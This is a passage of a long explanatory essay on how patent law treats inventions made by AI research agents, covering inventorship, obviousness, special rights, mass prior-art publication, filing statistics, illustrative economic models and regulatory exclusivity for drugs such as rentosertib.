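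The windfall argument holds only if the invention would appear anyway, which is uncertain because somebody has to pay for the machine. A patent on the agent itself might or might not be enough of a reward. De Rassenfosse and colleagues couldn't settle this, and in 2024 they thought there was an "uneasy case" for allowing patents on what such machines invent. The windfall argument is strongest where a firm can use the result immediately, as with a better setting for its own production line, and weakest for a drug that still needs clinical trials.

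### Leaving the inventions to everyone

The simplest remedy is to put AI-generated inventions in the public domain. American law already does roughly this in version A of the molecule story, if the firm is honest about the chemist's part.

In *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products*, Gabison reaches the same result by asking who should own the right. Giving it to the machine's creator, owner or operator, or to the machine itself, weakens the others' incentive to take part. If operators own the inventions, a creator who sells the machine must include the value of everything it might invent in the price, which could drive buyers away. If the creator owns them, operators have less reason to give the machine good problems. Gabison finds that theory can't show which choice does the least damage, and would therefore give the right to nobody and let the parties make money through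 contracts and other business models.

Gabison considers whether a court might extend an AI developer's rights to what its system creates. The developer's best precedent is *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a farmer who bought soybeans from a grain elevator, knowing that most of them carried Monsanto's patented resistance to herbicide, and planted them. The Court reasoned that a patent on a self-copying product would otherwise lose most of its value after the first sale. One obstacle for the developer is patent exhaustion, which limits what a patent owner can control after selling a product. The analogy also fits an agent that designs its own successor much better than one that finds a molecule, because the molecule is not a copy of the agent.

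Gabison's proposal is more practical now that most developers charge for access to their models, because they can earn something from every search without owning the results. But the drug company could pay its AI supplier and still lose its market to a rival that copies the molecule, since no contract binds the rival. Governments could instead offer inventors cash prizes, as the British Parliament did in the Longitude Act of 1714 for a way to find a ship's longitude. A prize leaves the invention free for all to use, but the government has to know what it wants and what that is worth.

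Sun (2023) takes a middle position. He would allow patents on AI-generated inventions if the owners accept legal responsibilities in return and the system keeps the public domain well supplied with free information.

### Scaling the patent to the machine's share

*Artificial Inventorship* proposes replacing the all-or-nothing patent with a sliding scale. It argues that the patent should get weaker as the AI's contribution grows, because an AI system needs no reward for inventing. It predicts that this would make access to inventions cheaper and follow-on research faster. The proposal also aims to stop a dominant company from getting long exclusivity in a field where it has no expertise, just because it owns an inventing machine.

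The chemist in version B altered the agent's molecule. If the scale shortened patents in proportion to the human contribution, and an examiner credited her with half the invention, her firm would get ten years of protection instead of twenty. Trials and approval could use up all of that time, and the trials cost the same whatever her share of the idea. A better design would keep the full term but narrow the patent to the exact molecule, leaving rivals free to develop similar ones. The firm could then stop copyists, while rivals would have to run their own trials.

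Either version needs a way to measure the AI's share, and there isn't a good one. In version B the chemist had nothing to alter until the agent proposed a molecule, and the agent would not have made her alteration. If we judge each by what would have happened without them, each is responsible for the whole invention. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. When two parties are both indispensable, it always gives them 50% each, whether the chemist worked for an hour or a year.

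Human judges don't solve the problem either. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) describes a study in which respondents, some of them experts, read short examples and said whether the person was the inventor. They disagreed. One considered the human responsible for the invention and the AI a drafting aid, while another thought the researcher had "merely asked an AI system to write a new patent claim". If people disagree about whether someone is the inventor, they are unlikely to agree on what percentage of the invention that person contributed. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) adds that agentic work mixes human guidance with the system's own adaptation, so a complete record of who did what might still not show who had the decisive idea.

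### A special right, and the temptation to avoid it

Other scholars would create a separate (sui generis) right for AI-generated inventions. Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, objects that patent law is based on human ingenuity but in practice rewards the first person to recognise what the machine has produced. He proposes a new category, the "emergent invention", with its own rules on ownership and scope.

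A separate right could also last for less time than a patent, because the World Trade Organization's twenty-year minimum for patents may not apply to it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues note that the EU's database right has so far survived challenges under the organisation's rules.

*Artificial Creations* (2020) describes an unusual way to set the length of protection: after the invention exists, an official would make the right last just long enough for the owner to recover its investment and earn a normal profit. This targets the windfall directly, because an invention that cost $5,000 would get very brief protection, while a drug that went through trials would get much longer.

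But the drawbacks are serious. Someone would have to audit the owner's costs, and an owner that expects to recover whatever it spends has little reason to spend less. Rivals could not plan for the protection's expiry, because its date would not be fixed in advance. The calculation must also allow for failures. If only one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market, a company that recovers only the cost of the successful one still loses what it spent on the other nine.

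Any weaker right for AI-generated inventions gives applicants a reason to hide the AI's role. After the USPTO began giving business method applications a second review in 2000, applicants wrote theirs to avoid the category, according to research by Allison and Hunter that de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite. An applicant who used an agent might only need to leave the agent out of the application. De Rassenfosse and colleagues share Abbott's worry that companies would choose between human researchers and AI based on which right they would get, and they expect lobbyists for other industries to ask for their own special categories.

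One proposal is a voluntary special route for patenting AI-generated inventions. A company could ask the patent office to certify that its machine reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then presume that the machine's later outputs were patentable and grant patents on them quickly, with random checks. In return, these patents might expire sooner or oblige the owner to license them on fair terms, subject to international rules. An applicant who wanted full protection could use the ordinary, slower route.

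The fast route gives a company a reason to admit that it used a machine, which the other special rights do not. But the company would send its minor inventions through it and keep the valuable ones for the ordinary route, where the windfalls are largest. De Rassenfosse and colleagues concede that certification would probably make patent portfolios and thickets larger. They mention application fees that rise with each invention from the same machine as another way to limit the number of patents.

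### How obviousness works

Obviousness avoids the labelling problem because the test is the same whoever or whatever made the invention. Examiners compare it with the prior art and ask whether the difference would have been obvious to a person having ordinary skill in the field. In American law they follow four steps from a 1966 Supreme Court case, *Graham v. John Deere*, which the USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

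1. Determine what the prior art contains. It includes work from the same field and work reasonably relevant to the inventor's problem.
2. Identify how the claimed invention differs from it.
3. Decide how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. The courts consider the kinds of problem that arise, earlier solutions, how fast the field moves, how sophisticated the technology is and how educated its workers are.
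4. Weigh outside evidence, such as commercial success, the failure of others to solve the problem, unexpected results, or several people making the same invention at about the same time.

The skilled person is a legal fiction who knows all the relevant prior art but has only "ordinary creativity", in the words of the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *KSR v. Teleflex*. Under *KSR*, an examiner may also call a solution obvious to try when the field offered a limited number of identified, predictable options. The examiner must judge obviousness as of the filing date, without hindsight.

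Giving this notional person better tools makes more inventions obvious. Dornis reports that in 2018, experts at a meeting of the patent offices of Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China agreed that human skill should remain the standard. But chemists use the same equipment as their colleagues, so if most of them now run an agent, a skilled person without one no longer represents ordinary skill.

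### What becomes obvious if the skilled person has an agent

Abbott argues in *Everything Is Obvious* that once inventive machines are standard in a field, the skilled person used to judge obviousness should be someone using such a machine, or the machine itself. Unlike the traditional skilled person, the machine can innovate and consider all the prior art. As machines improve, the bar for patentability keeps rising until they make innovative work obvious, which Abbott says would mean "the end of patents, at least as they are now".

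His first step seems right, and the change has a larger effect than it first appears. A human chemist working on a protein would not have searched the literature on, say, battery coatings, so the law has a reason to leave unrelated fields out of the comparison. An agent searches every field, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that this limit on which fields count could disappear.

The conclusion that everything becomes obvious assumes that ordinary agents can do whatever the best ones can, because the legal test is based on ordinary skill. A company with a much better agent than its competitors could still find things that theirs would miss, and would still get patents. So could a company with private measurements, because secret data are not prior art. If everyone has an agent, a higher bar would therefore direct patents toward the firms with the strongest systems and the largest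 private datasets. This is a problem for people who support a higher bar because they fear concentration. King also warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power.

Some scholars dismissed Abbott's scenario as science fiction because AI systems worked only within limits that people had specified. Agents that choose their own experiments have weakened this objection, but it still partly holds in laboratory science because an agent can suggest a molecule without being able to predict whether it will work.

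In version A, an examiner could find the result obvious because any chemist with a similar agent would have run the same search and found something. She could also find it non-obvious because nobody would have expected this particular molecule to succeed. The chance that the search finds something may be close to 100%, while the chance that this particular molecule succeeds may be far below 1%. Obviousness concerns the claimed molecule, which favours the applicant, but the windfall argument concerns the search. Examiners will have to choose between these approaches as searches become more reliable.

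A higher bar for non-obviousness would apply to everyone, including inventors who have never used AI. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* raises the possibility that an invention would be obvious if an AI could have generated it unguided, even if a person made it. This follows from the purpose of the test, though it seems harsh on the inventor. The public gains little from a twenty-year patent on an invention that ordinary agents would soon have found.

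According to the USPTO, some commenters would treat an AI's contribution as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant showed otherwise. It cites comments from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and a computer industry association, among others. AUTM, which represents university technology managers, disagreed, saying that using AI should not make an invention more likely to be obvious. Under the US patent statute, how an invention was made can't defeat its patentability, so an automatic rule would probably need an act of Congress. It would also revive the incentive for applicants to hide their use of AI.

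Raising the skilled person's abilities may also help applicants, because the law uses the same notional person to judge enablement. If she has an agent that can fill gaps in a patent's instructions, the applicant may need to explain less and may be able to claim a wider group of molecules. A tougher obviousness test could therefore produce fewer patents, each broader and less informative. The USPTO asked the public how AI should change the amount of experimentation that a patent may leave to its readers.

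The most serious objection is that a drug can be obvious and still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to test in trials, so a higher bar would remove patents from some of the inventions that de Rassenfosse wants to exempt. He and his 2024 co-authors imagine an extreme case in which everyone knows every compound that might treat a disease, so nobody can invent a drug any more. A government could then auction the exclusive right to test and sell each compound, as governments auction radio spectrum. They offer this as a thought experiment and have not analysed it, but it would reward testing, which would still be expensive.

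### Proving what an agent would have found

Even if the law assumed that the skilled person had an AI agent, a rival would have to show what that agent would have found on the filing date. De Rassenfosse and colleagues argue that we can accept that one chemist may have had an idea her equally trained colleagues would have missed, but that it is much harder to distinguish the machine that found an invention from a hypothetical ordinary machine that could have found it.

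Rerunning the search to test whether an ordinary agent would have found the molecule can mislead in several ways. A newer model may have read the patent or a paper about the molecule during training. The rival's lawyers know the answer and can write a prompt that leads toward it. AI systems also give different results each time. Suppose an ordinary agent has a 2% chance of finding the molecule in a single run. If the rival repeats the run 100 times, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A rival that showed the court only the successful run would make a lucky result look like one the agent reliably finds.

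In April 2024, the USPTO asked the public about several of these problems: how to determine which AI tools are in common use in a field, what to do about models with information from after the filing date, and how anyone can have a reasonable expectation of success from an unpredictable system. The notice changed no rules, and the office doesn't appear to have answered the questions since.

A court could reduce the problem by having a neutral expert write the prompt from the prior art alone, use a model frozen before the filing date and report every run. It would still have to decide how often the agent must succeed, and somebody would have to pay for 200 laboratory tests each time. The fourth *Graham* step already allows cheaper evidence. If three companies with different agents independently reported the same molecule within a few months, that would be better evidence of whether it was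 obvious than any reconstruction years later. But courts lack this evidence whenever the other companies keep their results secret.

### Publishing inventions by the million

A company can stop others from patenting an invention by publishing it first. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point to an existing project called All Prior Art and think firms might flood a field with machine-written disclosures to keep it open for their own products. Igbokwe (2024), in *Human to machine innovation*, warns that adding AI inventions to the prior art would make a great many later human and AI inventions obvious.

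Under American rules, a publication defeats the novelty of a later patent claim if it discloses every element of the invention and an interested, skilled person could find it with reasonable diligence. The USPTO then presumes that the publication describes something that works, and the applicant must prove otherwise. Even a description of something that doesn't work can be used as evidence of obviousness for whatever it teaches. These rules apply equally to human and machine authors, so a made-up claim in a document nobody has read might cause a real inventor to lose her patent.

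The USPTO asked whether that should change. Its questions included whether the law requires a human author, whether applicants should say when a document they submit came from an AI, and how AI hallucinations should affect a document's status. It also asked whether there could be so much machine-written material that it stops being accessible, because nobody could find the relevant page. That would be an odd safeguard, since a company would weaken its own disclosures by publishing too many. It also may not last, because AI makes such material easier to search. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot programme that gives applicants an AI-generated prior art search before examination, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

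The presumption that a publication works is the best place to treat machine-generated disclosures differently. It makes sense for a scientific paper, whose author usually made the thing described, but much less sense for one of ten million structures that a program listed without testing any. If a patent office dropped the presumption for disclosures that no person had checked, the publisher or a rival would have to show that the description was usable. Patent offices would first need to know which disclosures came from machines, but publishers have less to gain by hiding this than patent applicants do, unless they are publishing to block someone else's patent.

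Mass publication would not rule out every patent in a field. As the AZT patents show, a company that discovers what a known molecule is good for may still be able to patent that use. But the structure itself would be free to everyone, and a use patent is harder to enforce when doctors can prescribe the same compound for other purposes.

Patent offices faced an earlier flood of applications in the 1990s, when new sequencing methods led many applicants to claim small fragments of DNA. The USPTO estimated that a single examiner would need more than 90 years to work through them. It considered making applicants search the prior art themselves, and it successfully pressed for a rule requiring applicants to say what the underlying gene does. Strictly applying the same usefulness requirement would filter out many machine-generated claims without anyone having to ask who wrote them.

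### What the filing figures count

Counts of AI patents mostly measure something other than inventions made by machines, though people often cite their rapid growth as a sign that such inventions have begun to arrive in large numbers. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts patent families, each of which covers one invention however many countries it is filed in. *Inventing AI* (2026), from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, counts applications. The company's separate release, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), covers grants, and 9to5Mac reported the company's totals for the United States.

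| What the 2025 figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Published patent families on any kind of AI, worldwide | More than 435,000 | WIPO |
| Applications on any kind of AI, worldwide | 209,518 | IFI CLAIMS |
| AI patents granted, worldwide | 107,279 | IFI CLAIMS |
| Published patent families on generative AI, worldwide | 37,808 | WIPO |
| US applications in all fields | 393,344 | 9to5Mac |

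The AI rows count inventions about AI, such as a way to train a model, and people could have made most of them. An AI-generated molecule would normally appear under chemistry. The first two rows differ by a factor of two, mainly because the two organisations define and count AI patents differently.

A flood of machine-made applications should show up in the last row, but US applications fell by 8.6% in 2025. This is only weak evidence against a flood. If the total counts published applications, the 18-month publication delay means that most of them were filed before mid-2024, when research agents were much less capable.

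So far, the ownership figures don't show the concentration that critics fear. Samsung filed the most AI patent applications in 2025, but its 2,162 applications were only about 1% of the world total counted by IFI CLAIMS. Many of the companies that build the leading models file very few. OpenAI filed 35 applications worldwide and Anthropic filed 8, while IFI CLAIMS found no patents held by DeepSeek or xAI. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively.

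One company can quickly build a large portfolio of generative AI patents. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, became the largest owner. Nearly all of its 2,985 patent families were published in 2025, when they made up close to 8% of new families in the field worldwide. The National Law Review notes that six of the ten largest applicants are based in China. But only about 9% of the families published in 2025 had appeared in more than one jurisdiction, partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home and partly because many applicants file abroad later. A large portfolio in one country may therefore do little to restrict competitors elsewhere.

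To measure AI-generated inventions, patent offices would need to ask applicants how much AI contributed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues recommend requiring this disclosure mainly for that reason, and would test later reforms with randomised trials where possible. For now, a patent on the molecule in version A that names the chemist as inventor looks like any other drug patent in the statistics.

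## Do developers need patents on what their agents discover?

Weakening patents on AI-generated inventions would do the public little harm if companies would build research agents, and sell what the agents find, without patents. Patents could influence whether a company assigns research to an agent or to people before the work starts, and whether it spends money turning a result into a product afterward.

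### Choosing between an agent and people

Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, study the earlier choice with a formal model. A firm that invests in innovation decides how much to rely on AI and how much on skilled staff. The state aims to protect only work with enough human input, but it sees only a noisy signal of that input. Relying more on staff therefore raises a firm's chance of protection but doesn't guarantee it, and a firm that relied mostly on AI will sometimes get protection anyway.

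Whether a company can get a patent depends roughly on the evidence of human conception it can produce. Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, imagine a laboratory platform that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results by itself until it finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times more active. They think the danger for the company is that it may be unable to prove what any person invented, not that it used AI. Records of the human contribution make the evidence more reliable, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers them necessary for any organisation that wants protection.

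In the model, the rule can "kill" AI use when the chance of protection falls steeply as a firm uses more AI and protection is worth a lot to the firm. Such a firm hires people for work that AI could do more cheaply. The effect is weaker when the signal of AI use is very noisy, because using more AI then barely changes the firm's odds of protection and it chooses the cheaper method. Most patent offices are close to this case when an application arrives, since they accept whichever inventor the applicant names. An American court might examine the same patent much more closely years later.

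AI can also make the intellectual property system obsolete. If it makes innovation cheap enough, firms will innovate without protection, and exclusive rights will then raise prices without producing any extra innovation. But *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), from Purdue's Daniels School of Business, adds that society may value human involvement for its own sake, because people enjoy creative work, because work gives them dignity, or because knowledge spreads when people do research. In that case, it may make sense to keep favouring human work, with protection acting as a subsidy for employing people.

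The model also covers buyers who prefer things made by people but can't tell which things those are. They pay less for everything, which discourages firms from using human talent. Protection that depends on human input can reassure these buyers, partly by certifying that people contributed. This matters for novels and music but less for drugs, because patients mostly care whether a drug works.

Purdue's Daniels School of Business expects copyright offices to adopt strict rules and suggests that patents may become obsolete as AI improves. The patent prediction seems too broad, because AI can lower the cost of finding a molecule without lowering the cost of testing it.

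The human-inventor rule doesn't appear to have stopped companies adopting AI. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) recorded when companies installed AI products and found that adopters went on to patent more than other companies. The adopters' later patents had more citations and claims, and the adopters also spent more on research and development. Some of these differences may reflect the kind of company that adopts AI early. The study also covers AI products in general, most of which people presumably used as tools. The findings suggest that companies can still patent plenty of AI-assisted inventions under the rule, like version B of the molecule story, but they provide little evidence about version A, in which the agent worked almost alone.

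### The choice in figures

A simple rule captures the main trade-off. An agent is the better choice if the money it saves is more than the fall in the chance of a patent multiplied by the value of exclusivity:

saving > (patent odds with people − patent odds with an agent) × (value with a patent − value without one)

This is a simplification, not the formula of Döttling and colleagues. The figures below are invented for illustration, and values are in millions of dollars.

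| | Drug | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Value with a patent | 1,000 | 20 |
| Value without a patent | 100 | 15 |
| Value of exclusivity | 900 | 5 |
| Patent odds if people lead the research | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patent odds if an agent leads it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from using the agent | 0.4 × 900 = 360 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

The drug company should use the agent only if doing so saves more than $360 million. The software company needs to save only $2 million, so for most projects it can ignore patent law when choosing how to do the research.

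The drug company could also keep using the agent and add human work to improve its patent odds. Each 0.1 added to those odds is worth $90 million, so the company would pay up to that much for work that raised them from 0.5 to 0.6. It might ask a chemist to alter the agent's molecule and carefully record her reasons. The rule is therefore more likely to make drug companies add people to an agent's work than give up the agent.

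The odds that the patent would hold up are the least certain part of this calculation. No court has struck down a patent because an agent did the inventing, so nobody knows the odds for agent-led research. A company that expects nobody to question its named inventor might put them at 0.85, which would make its expected loss $45 million. A company with a complete record of its agent making the discovery almost unaided might put them at 0.1, and its expected loss would be $720 million.

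A developer that only sells access to its agent has no molecule to patent, but the rule can still affect its income. Suppose the agent would save the drug company $400 million in research costs. If using it also caused an expected loss of $360 million on the patent, the company would pay at most $40 million for the agent. If using it did not reduce the company's patent odds, the company would pay up to $400 million. Competition between developers would keep the actual price well below either maximum, so the developer would not collect the whole difference. Still, a developer with many drug companies as customers has a reason to care whether they can get patents.

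### When nobody pays for the trials

So far the calculation has assumed that the drug reaches the market whoever finds it. If clinical trials cost $600 million, and research costs $320 million when people do it and $20 million when an agent does, the result depends heavily on when the company learns whether its patent is valid.

| Expected profit | Company learns after the trials | Company learns before the trials |
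|---|---|---|
| People lead | 910 − 600 − 320 = −10 | 0.9 × (1,000 − 600) − 320 = 40 |
| Agent leads | 550 − 600 − 20 = −70 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 600) − 20 = 180 |

The 910 and 550 are the average values of the drug at each set of patent odds. If the company learns the patent outcome only after the trials, it loses money on average with either method, so it develops nothing. If the agent's discoveries had the same patent odds as people's, the agent's low research costs would give the company an expected profit of $290 million. In this example, the human-inventor rule saves no research jobs and keeps a drug from patients.

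If the company learns before the trials whether the patent will hold, it can drop the drug when the patent fails and save the $600 million. The agent then becomes the better choice, even though its patent odds are still only 0.5. An early, final ruling on inventorship would therefore rescue some drugs without relaxing the standard. Under American law the ruling tends to come late, because a rival has the most reason to challenge the patent once the trials have succeeded and the drug is worth copying.

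### What happened when inventions were free

In *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman consider a deliberately extreme case in which a machine invents at no cost, so the only cost left is commercialising the invention. Rivals could still avoid that cost by copying the finished product.

They compare such an invention to fresh air, which nobody can normally sell because everyone has it. The Swiss startup Swissbreeze sells canned Alpine air, but only because clean air is scarce in some cities. A patent creates a similar scarcity for inventions. They acknowledge that the argument does not extend to an invention that is ready to use and needs no further spending, because competing firms will adopt it at once and customers will get the whole benefit.

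Their main evidence is American research policy before 1980. The US government used to keep the title to inventions it had paid for and licensed them only non-exclusively, so any company could use them but none could keep rivals out. For companies, government research was rather like an invention machine, because it supplied ideas they hadn't paid to invent. Federal agencies held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them. Where the government had let companies keep the title, 25–30% were licensed. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities and other research bodies to patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively, and university patenting and licensing income rose.

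The gap in licensing rates is large, but it probably exaggerates the effect of exclusivity. Companies had most reason to keep title to inventions they already meant to use, which would have left the agencies with the less promising ones. A licence is also an imperfect measure of use, since a company that doesn't expect the government to sue has little reason to ask for one. The rise in university patenting coincided with the growth of biotechnology, which would have produced many patentable inventions under the old rules too. The episode shows that making an invention free isn't enough to get it used, but it doesn't show that patents would have got most of those inventions used.

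Universities also differ from many owners of research agents because they rarely make products, so someone else has to take over their inventions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues accept that a firm that both invents and sells may earn enough without patents on everything its agent finds. That is plausible for a manufacturer whose agent improves its own factory, but much less plausible for a drug company.

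A patent matters more when the inventor wants to sell the idea. A buyer won't pay for a molecule without knowing what it is, but once the seller reveals the structure, the buyer may no longer need to pay. A patent lets the seller reveal it safely, and companies can find the invention by searching published applications. Studies cited in *AI-Generated Inventions* found that 12–16% of US patents change hands during their lifetime, as do 12% of European patents on medical technology. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors speculate that invention machines will increase this trade, because building one takes such different skills from running a trial or a factory. Other scholars think contracts can protect shared ideas well enough, but contracts work better for a company dealing with a partner it knows than for a small AI company offering a molecule to strangers.

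### Costs that an agent can't remove

Assuming that invention is free is no longer so extreme for some kinds of research. But Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect physical testing to stay expensive without heavy investment in laboratories and other facilities. Drug development could be an early example. Computational drug design has improved for decades, but the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

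Several of the limits don't depend on intelligence. Trials need human volunteers, and many already end early because they can't recruit enough. Treatments for cancer or dementia need years of follow-up, since an agent can't speed up the course of a disease. Personalised medicine could make recruitment harder, because each new treatment would suit fewer patients. Researchers testing a drought-resistant crop also have to wait for it to grow through one or more seasons in different climates.

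AI may still reduce some of these costs. A predictive model could reject drugs that are likely to fail, and software could find suitable patients by reading health records. In the invented example, cutting trial costs from $600 million to $500 million would turn the agent-led drug's expected loss of $70 million into an expected profit of $30 million, with the chance of a patent still at 0.5. So AI can reduce a company's need for a patent, but only if it makes testing cheaper as well as discovery.

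A patent's term runs from the filing date, not the first sale, so longer clinical trials leave less of the term in which to sell the drug. A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show fairly quickly whether a drug extends their lives, but a trial in early-stage patients, or of a drug meant to prevent cancer, takes much longer. In a 2015 study, the economists Eric Budish and Heidi Williams and the legal scholar Benjamin Roin found that companies invested less in the cancer research that took longer.

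Two comparisons suggest that the delay caused at least part of the difference. Publicly funded trials were less skewed toward short projects. The pattern was also weaker for blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as changes in blood tests, in place of survival. But the fixed patent term is only one explanation, since company managers may also be too impatient. The study is better evidence that companies care about how soon and for how long they can earn money than that the patent system is the only way to let them earn it.

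Research agents could make this problem worse. If the drug company's agent finds fifty promising molecules and the company can afford to test only two at a time, half the patent term on the thirtieth may have passed before its trials begin. The company could wait to file, but the easier agents make discovery, the greater the risk that another company will find the same molecule and file first.

### What developers do now

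Developers already spend money on using AI to prove theorems, which nobody can patent, and they publish the results. Tomašev and colleagues describe the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, as the "fairly capital-intensive" work of a large group of agents running on the most advanced models. AI systems have also produced a steady stream of proofs for less famous open problems.

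They probably publish because a famous proof shows customers and investors what a model can do and attracts researchers who want to work on the next one. The proof can do this only if other people can read and check it. Checking takes little effort, because a program such as Lean can verify a formal proof automatically. The developer pays all its costs before publication, so it has no later expense that a rival could avoid by copying.

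This is good evidence that the largest developers will build capable research agents without patents on the output, as their willingness to give customers the output rights already suggested. But theorems are close to an ideal case for publication, and the evidence doesn't carry over to drugs. The developers also gave up nothing by publishing, because they couldn't have patented the theorems. New algorithms would be a somewhat better test, because a faster algorithm can cut a developer's own computing bill even if everyone else uses it too.

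Rentosertib, the lung drug whose patents name only people as inventors, is the clearest case on the other side. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says it needs 12 to 18 months on average to choose a candidate for preclinical development, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. It says it made and tested fewer than 80 for rentosertib.

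Testing in people has taken much longer. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, which should show whether the gain lasts. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

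Insilico Medicine's pipeline narrows in the same way. The company has chosen 31 preclinical candidates, of which 13 are cleared for human trials and 8 are in Phase I. Rentosertib is its first drug to reach Phase III. An agent that doubled the number of candidates would not double the number of drugs unless somebody also paid for more trials.

Secrecy could not protect this investment, because Insilico and its collaborators have published the chemistry and the trial results in journals. The company obtained patents and named people who could plausibly claim to be inventors, as we would expect from the argument about commercialisation costs.

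Even so, we can't tell from rentosertib whether Insilico would have stopped without a patent. The company also wanted to prove that its platform works, and a successful drug helps it sell the platform's services. It also had another source of protection that doesn't depend on an inventor.

### What can replace a patent

Insilico Medicine reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave rentosertib orphan drug designation for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in February 2023. If the FDA approves an orphan drug, it generally can't approve the same drug from another company for the same disease for seven years. A drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before also gets five years of data exclusivity, during which a generic company generally can't apply for approval by relying on the original company's trials. Both rights go to the company that obtained the approval, and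 neither requires that a person conceived the molecule. The firm in version A could get them even if it stated openly that its agent did all the inventing.

These rights also begin when the drug is approved, so a long trial doesn't shorten them. That avoids the problem Budish, Roin and Williams identified. Roin argued in 2009 that drug companies abandon promising compounds when the patents look weak, and he proposed that the FDA reward successful trials with a long period of exclusivity. He was concerned with drugs that fail the novelty or obviousness tests, but the same remedy would work for drugs without a human inventor.

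In the invented example, if regulatory exclusivity raised the value of an unpatented drug from $100 million to $500 million, the expected loss from using an agent would fall from $360 million to $200 million. An agent-led drug would then be worth $750 million on average, leaving a profit of $130 million after trials and research, even if the company learned only at the end whether it had a patent. Research led by people would earn $30 million. The company would therefore use the agent and run the trials, and Congress would not have to change who counts as an inventor.

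In some cases the existing rights are weaker than that example assumes. Five years may not be enough to pay for a very large trial, and data exclusivity doesn't stop a rival from running its own trials, although few would spend that much to sell a copy. Orphan exclusivity is usually limited to drugs for rare diseases, and it covers only the disease the drug was approved for. Each country also sets its own terms. Longer exclusivity periods would raise prices for as long as they lasted, much as patents do, and would reward companies that already had good patents unless the exclusivity and the patent ran at the same time.

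Lead time, the advantage of reaching the market first, protects a product best when the product changes quickly and takes a while to copy. It explains most of the value that the software in the example keeps without a patent. Research agents may shorten lead time, since a rival's agent can study a new product and produce an equivalent within days. Agents help a rival less when it still has to build a new factory to make the product. Lead time offers little protection for drugs unless a regulator keeps copies off the market, because a generic company can usually make a small molecule easily.

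Subscriptions let developers with thousands of customers do without owning the molecules. They don't help a drug company recover the cost of its trials.

Patents on the agent itself give a developer some protection from copying, but probably less than people expect. De Rassenfosse and colleagues discuss an objection to patenting what agents discover, which is that someone who patents a machine for making screws doesn't get another patent on every screw. They answer that a screw is a physical object that can be sold once, while anyone can copy an invention, so an agent's owner can't capture an invention's value in the same way. Patents on agents are also hard to enforce, because a rival can run a copied method on its own servers, where the owner will rarely see it. And a twenty-year patent is worth little if developers replace their agents every few months. If other agents designed the agent,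 the inventorship question would also arise for the agent itself.

For some costly products, such as new battery materials, none of these substitutes works. Agents can search a huge number of possible compounds, but somebody still has to synthesise them and work out how to manufacture the chosen one in bulk. Buyers can take the battery apart and analyse the material. Regulators don't give its maker a period of exclusivity in return for testing it, and a large competitor with its own factories could soon catch up. A company without factories may therefore pay to develop the material only if it can get a patent, which in the United States requires that a person conceived the material.

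## Does the rule keep people in control of research or only on the form?

To get an American patent on the battery material, the company can give a chemist a real part in the idea, or it can name whoever ran the project and hope she contributed enough. If she didn't, she is a nominal inventor, a person named on the patent whose contribution may not meet the legal test. This needn't involve dishonesty, because scientists and their lawyers often can't tell how much contribution the test requires.

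Defenders of the human-inventor rule hope that companies will choose to give people a real part in the research. Whether companies do so depends largely on how much cheaper it is to improve their description of the research than to change how they do it.

### Changing the work or only the record

In the hypothetical drug example, each 0.1 increase in the probability of a valid patent was worth $90 million, so the company has a strong reason to raise that probability. It could have the chemist study the protein before the agent starts, fix part of the scaffold, and choose each new batch of molecules after seeing the last results. This might add weeks to a project whose main attraction was speed. Or the company could run the agent exactly as before and have her spend an afternoon writing down more of what she did.

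Better notes help only if a person made a contribution to record. In version A of the molecule story, the chemist only set a goal, so the company has to change how the work is done or accept the risk.

A company may also find out too late whether anyone qualifies as an inventor. If its patent lawyer first asks about inventorship when drafting the application, the agent has already finished, and the chemist can contribute only by altering the result. The rule then brings people in at the end of the project, when they have the least influence on what the agent does.

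### What lawyers advise

IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) recommends that inventors write their own dated statements of conception, describing the solution rather than the goal and explaining what the AI did and did not contribute. Companies should save prompts and outputs but not treat them as proof of conception. An engineer who asks for "a mechanism that resists rotation during installation" has only identified a problem, even if her request has a precise time stamp, and the model's answer doesn't show that she had the solution in mind. A record of the options she rejected and her reasons is better evidence, but companies tend to throw it away.

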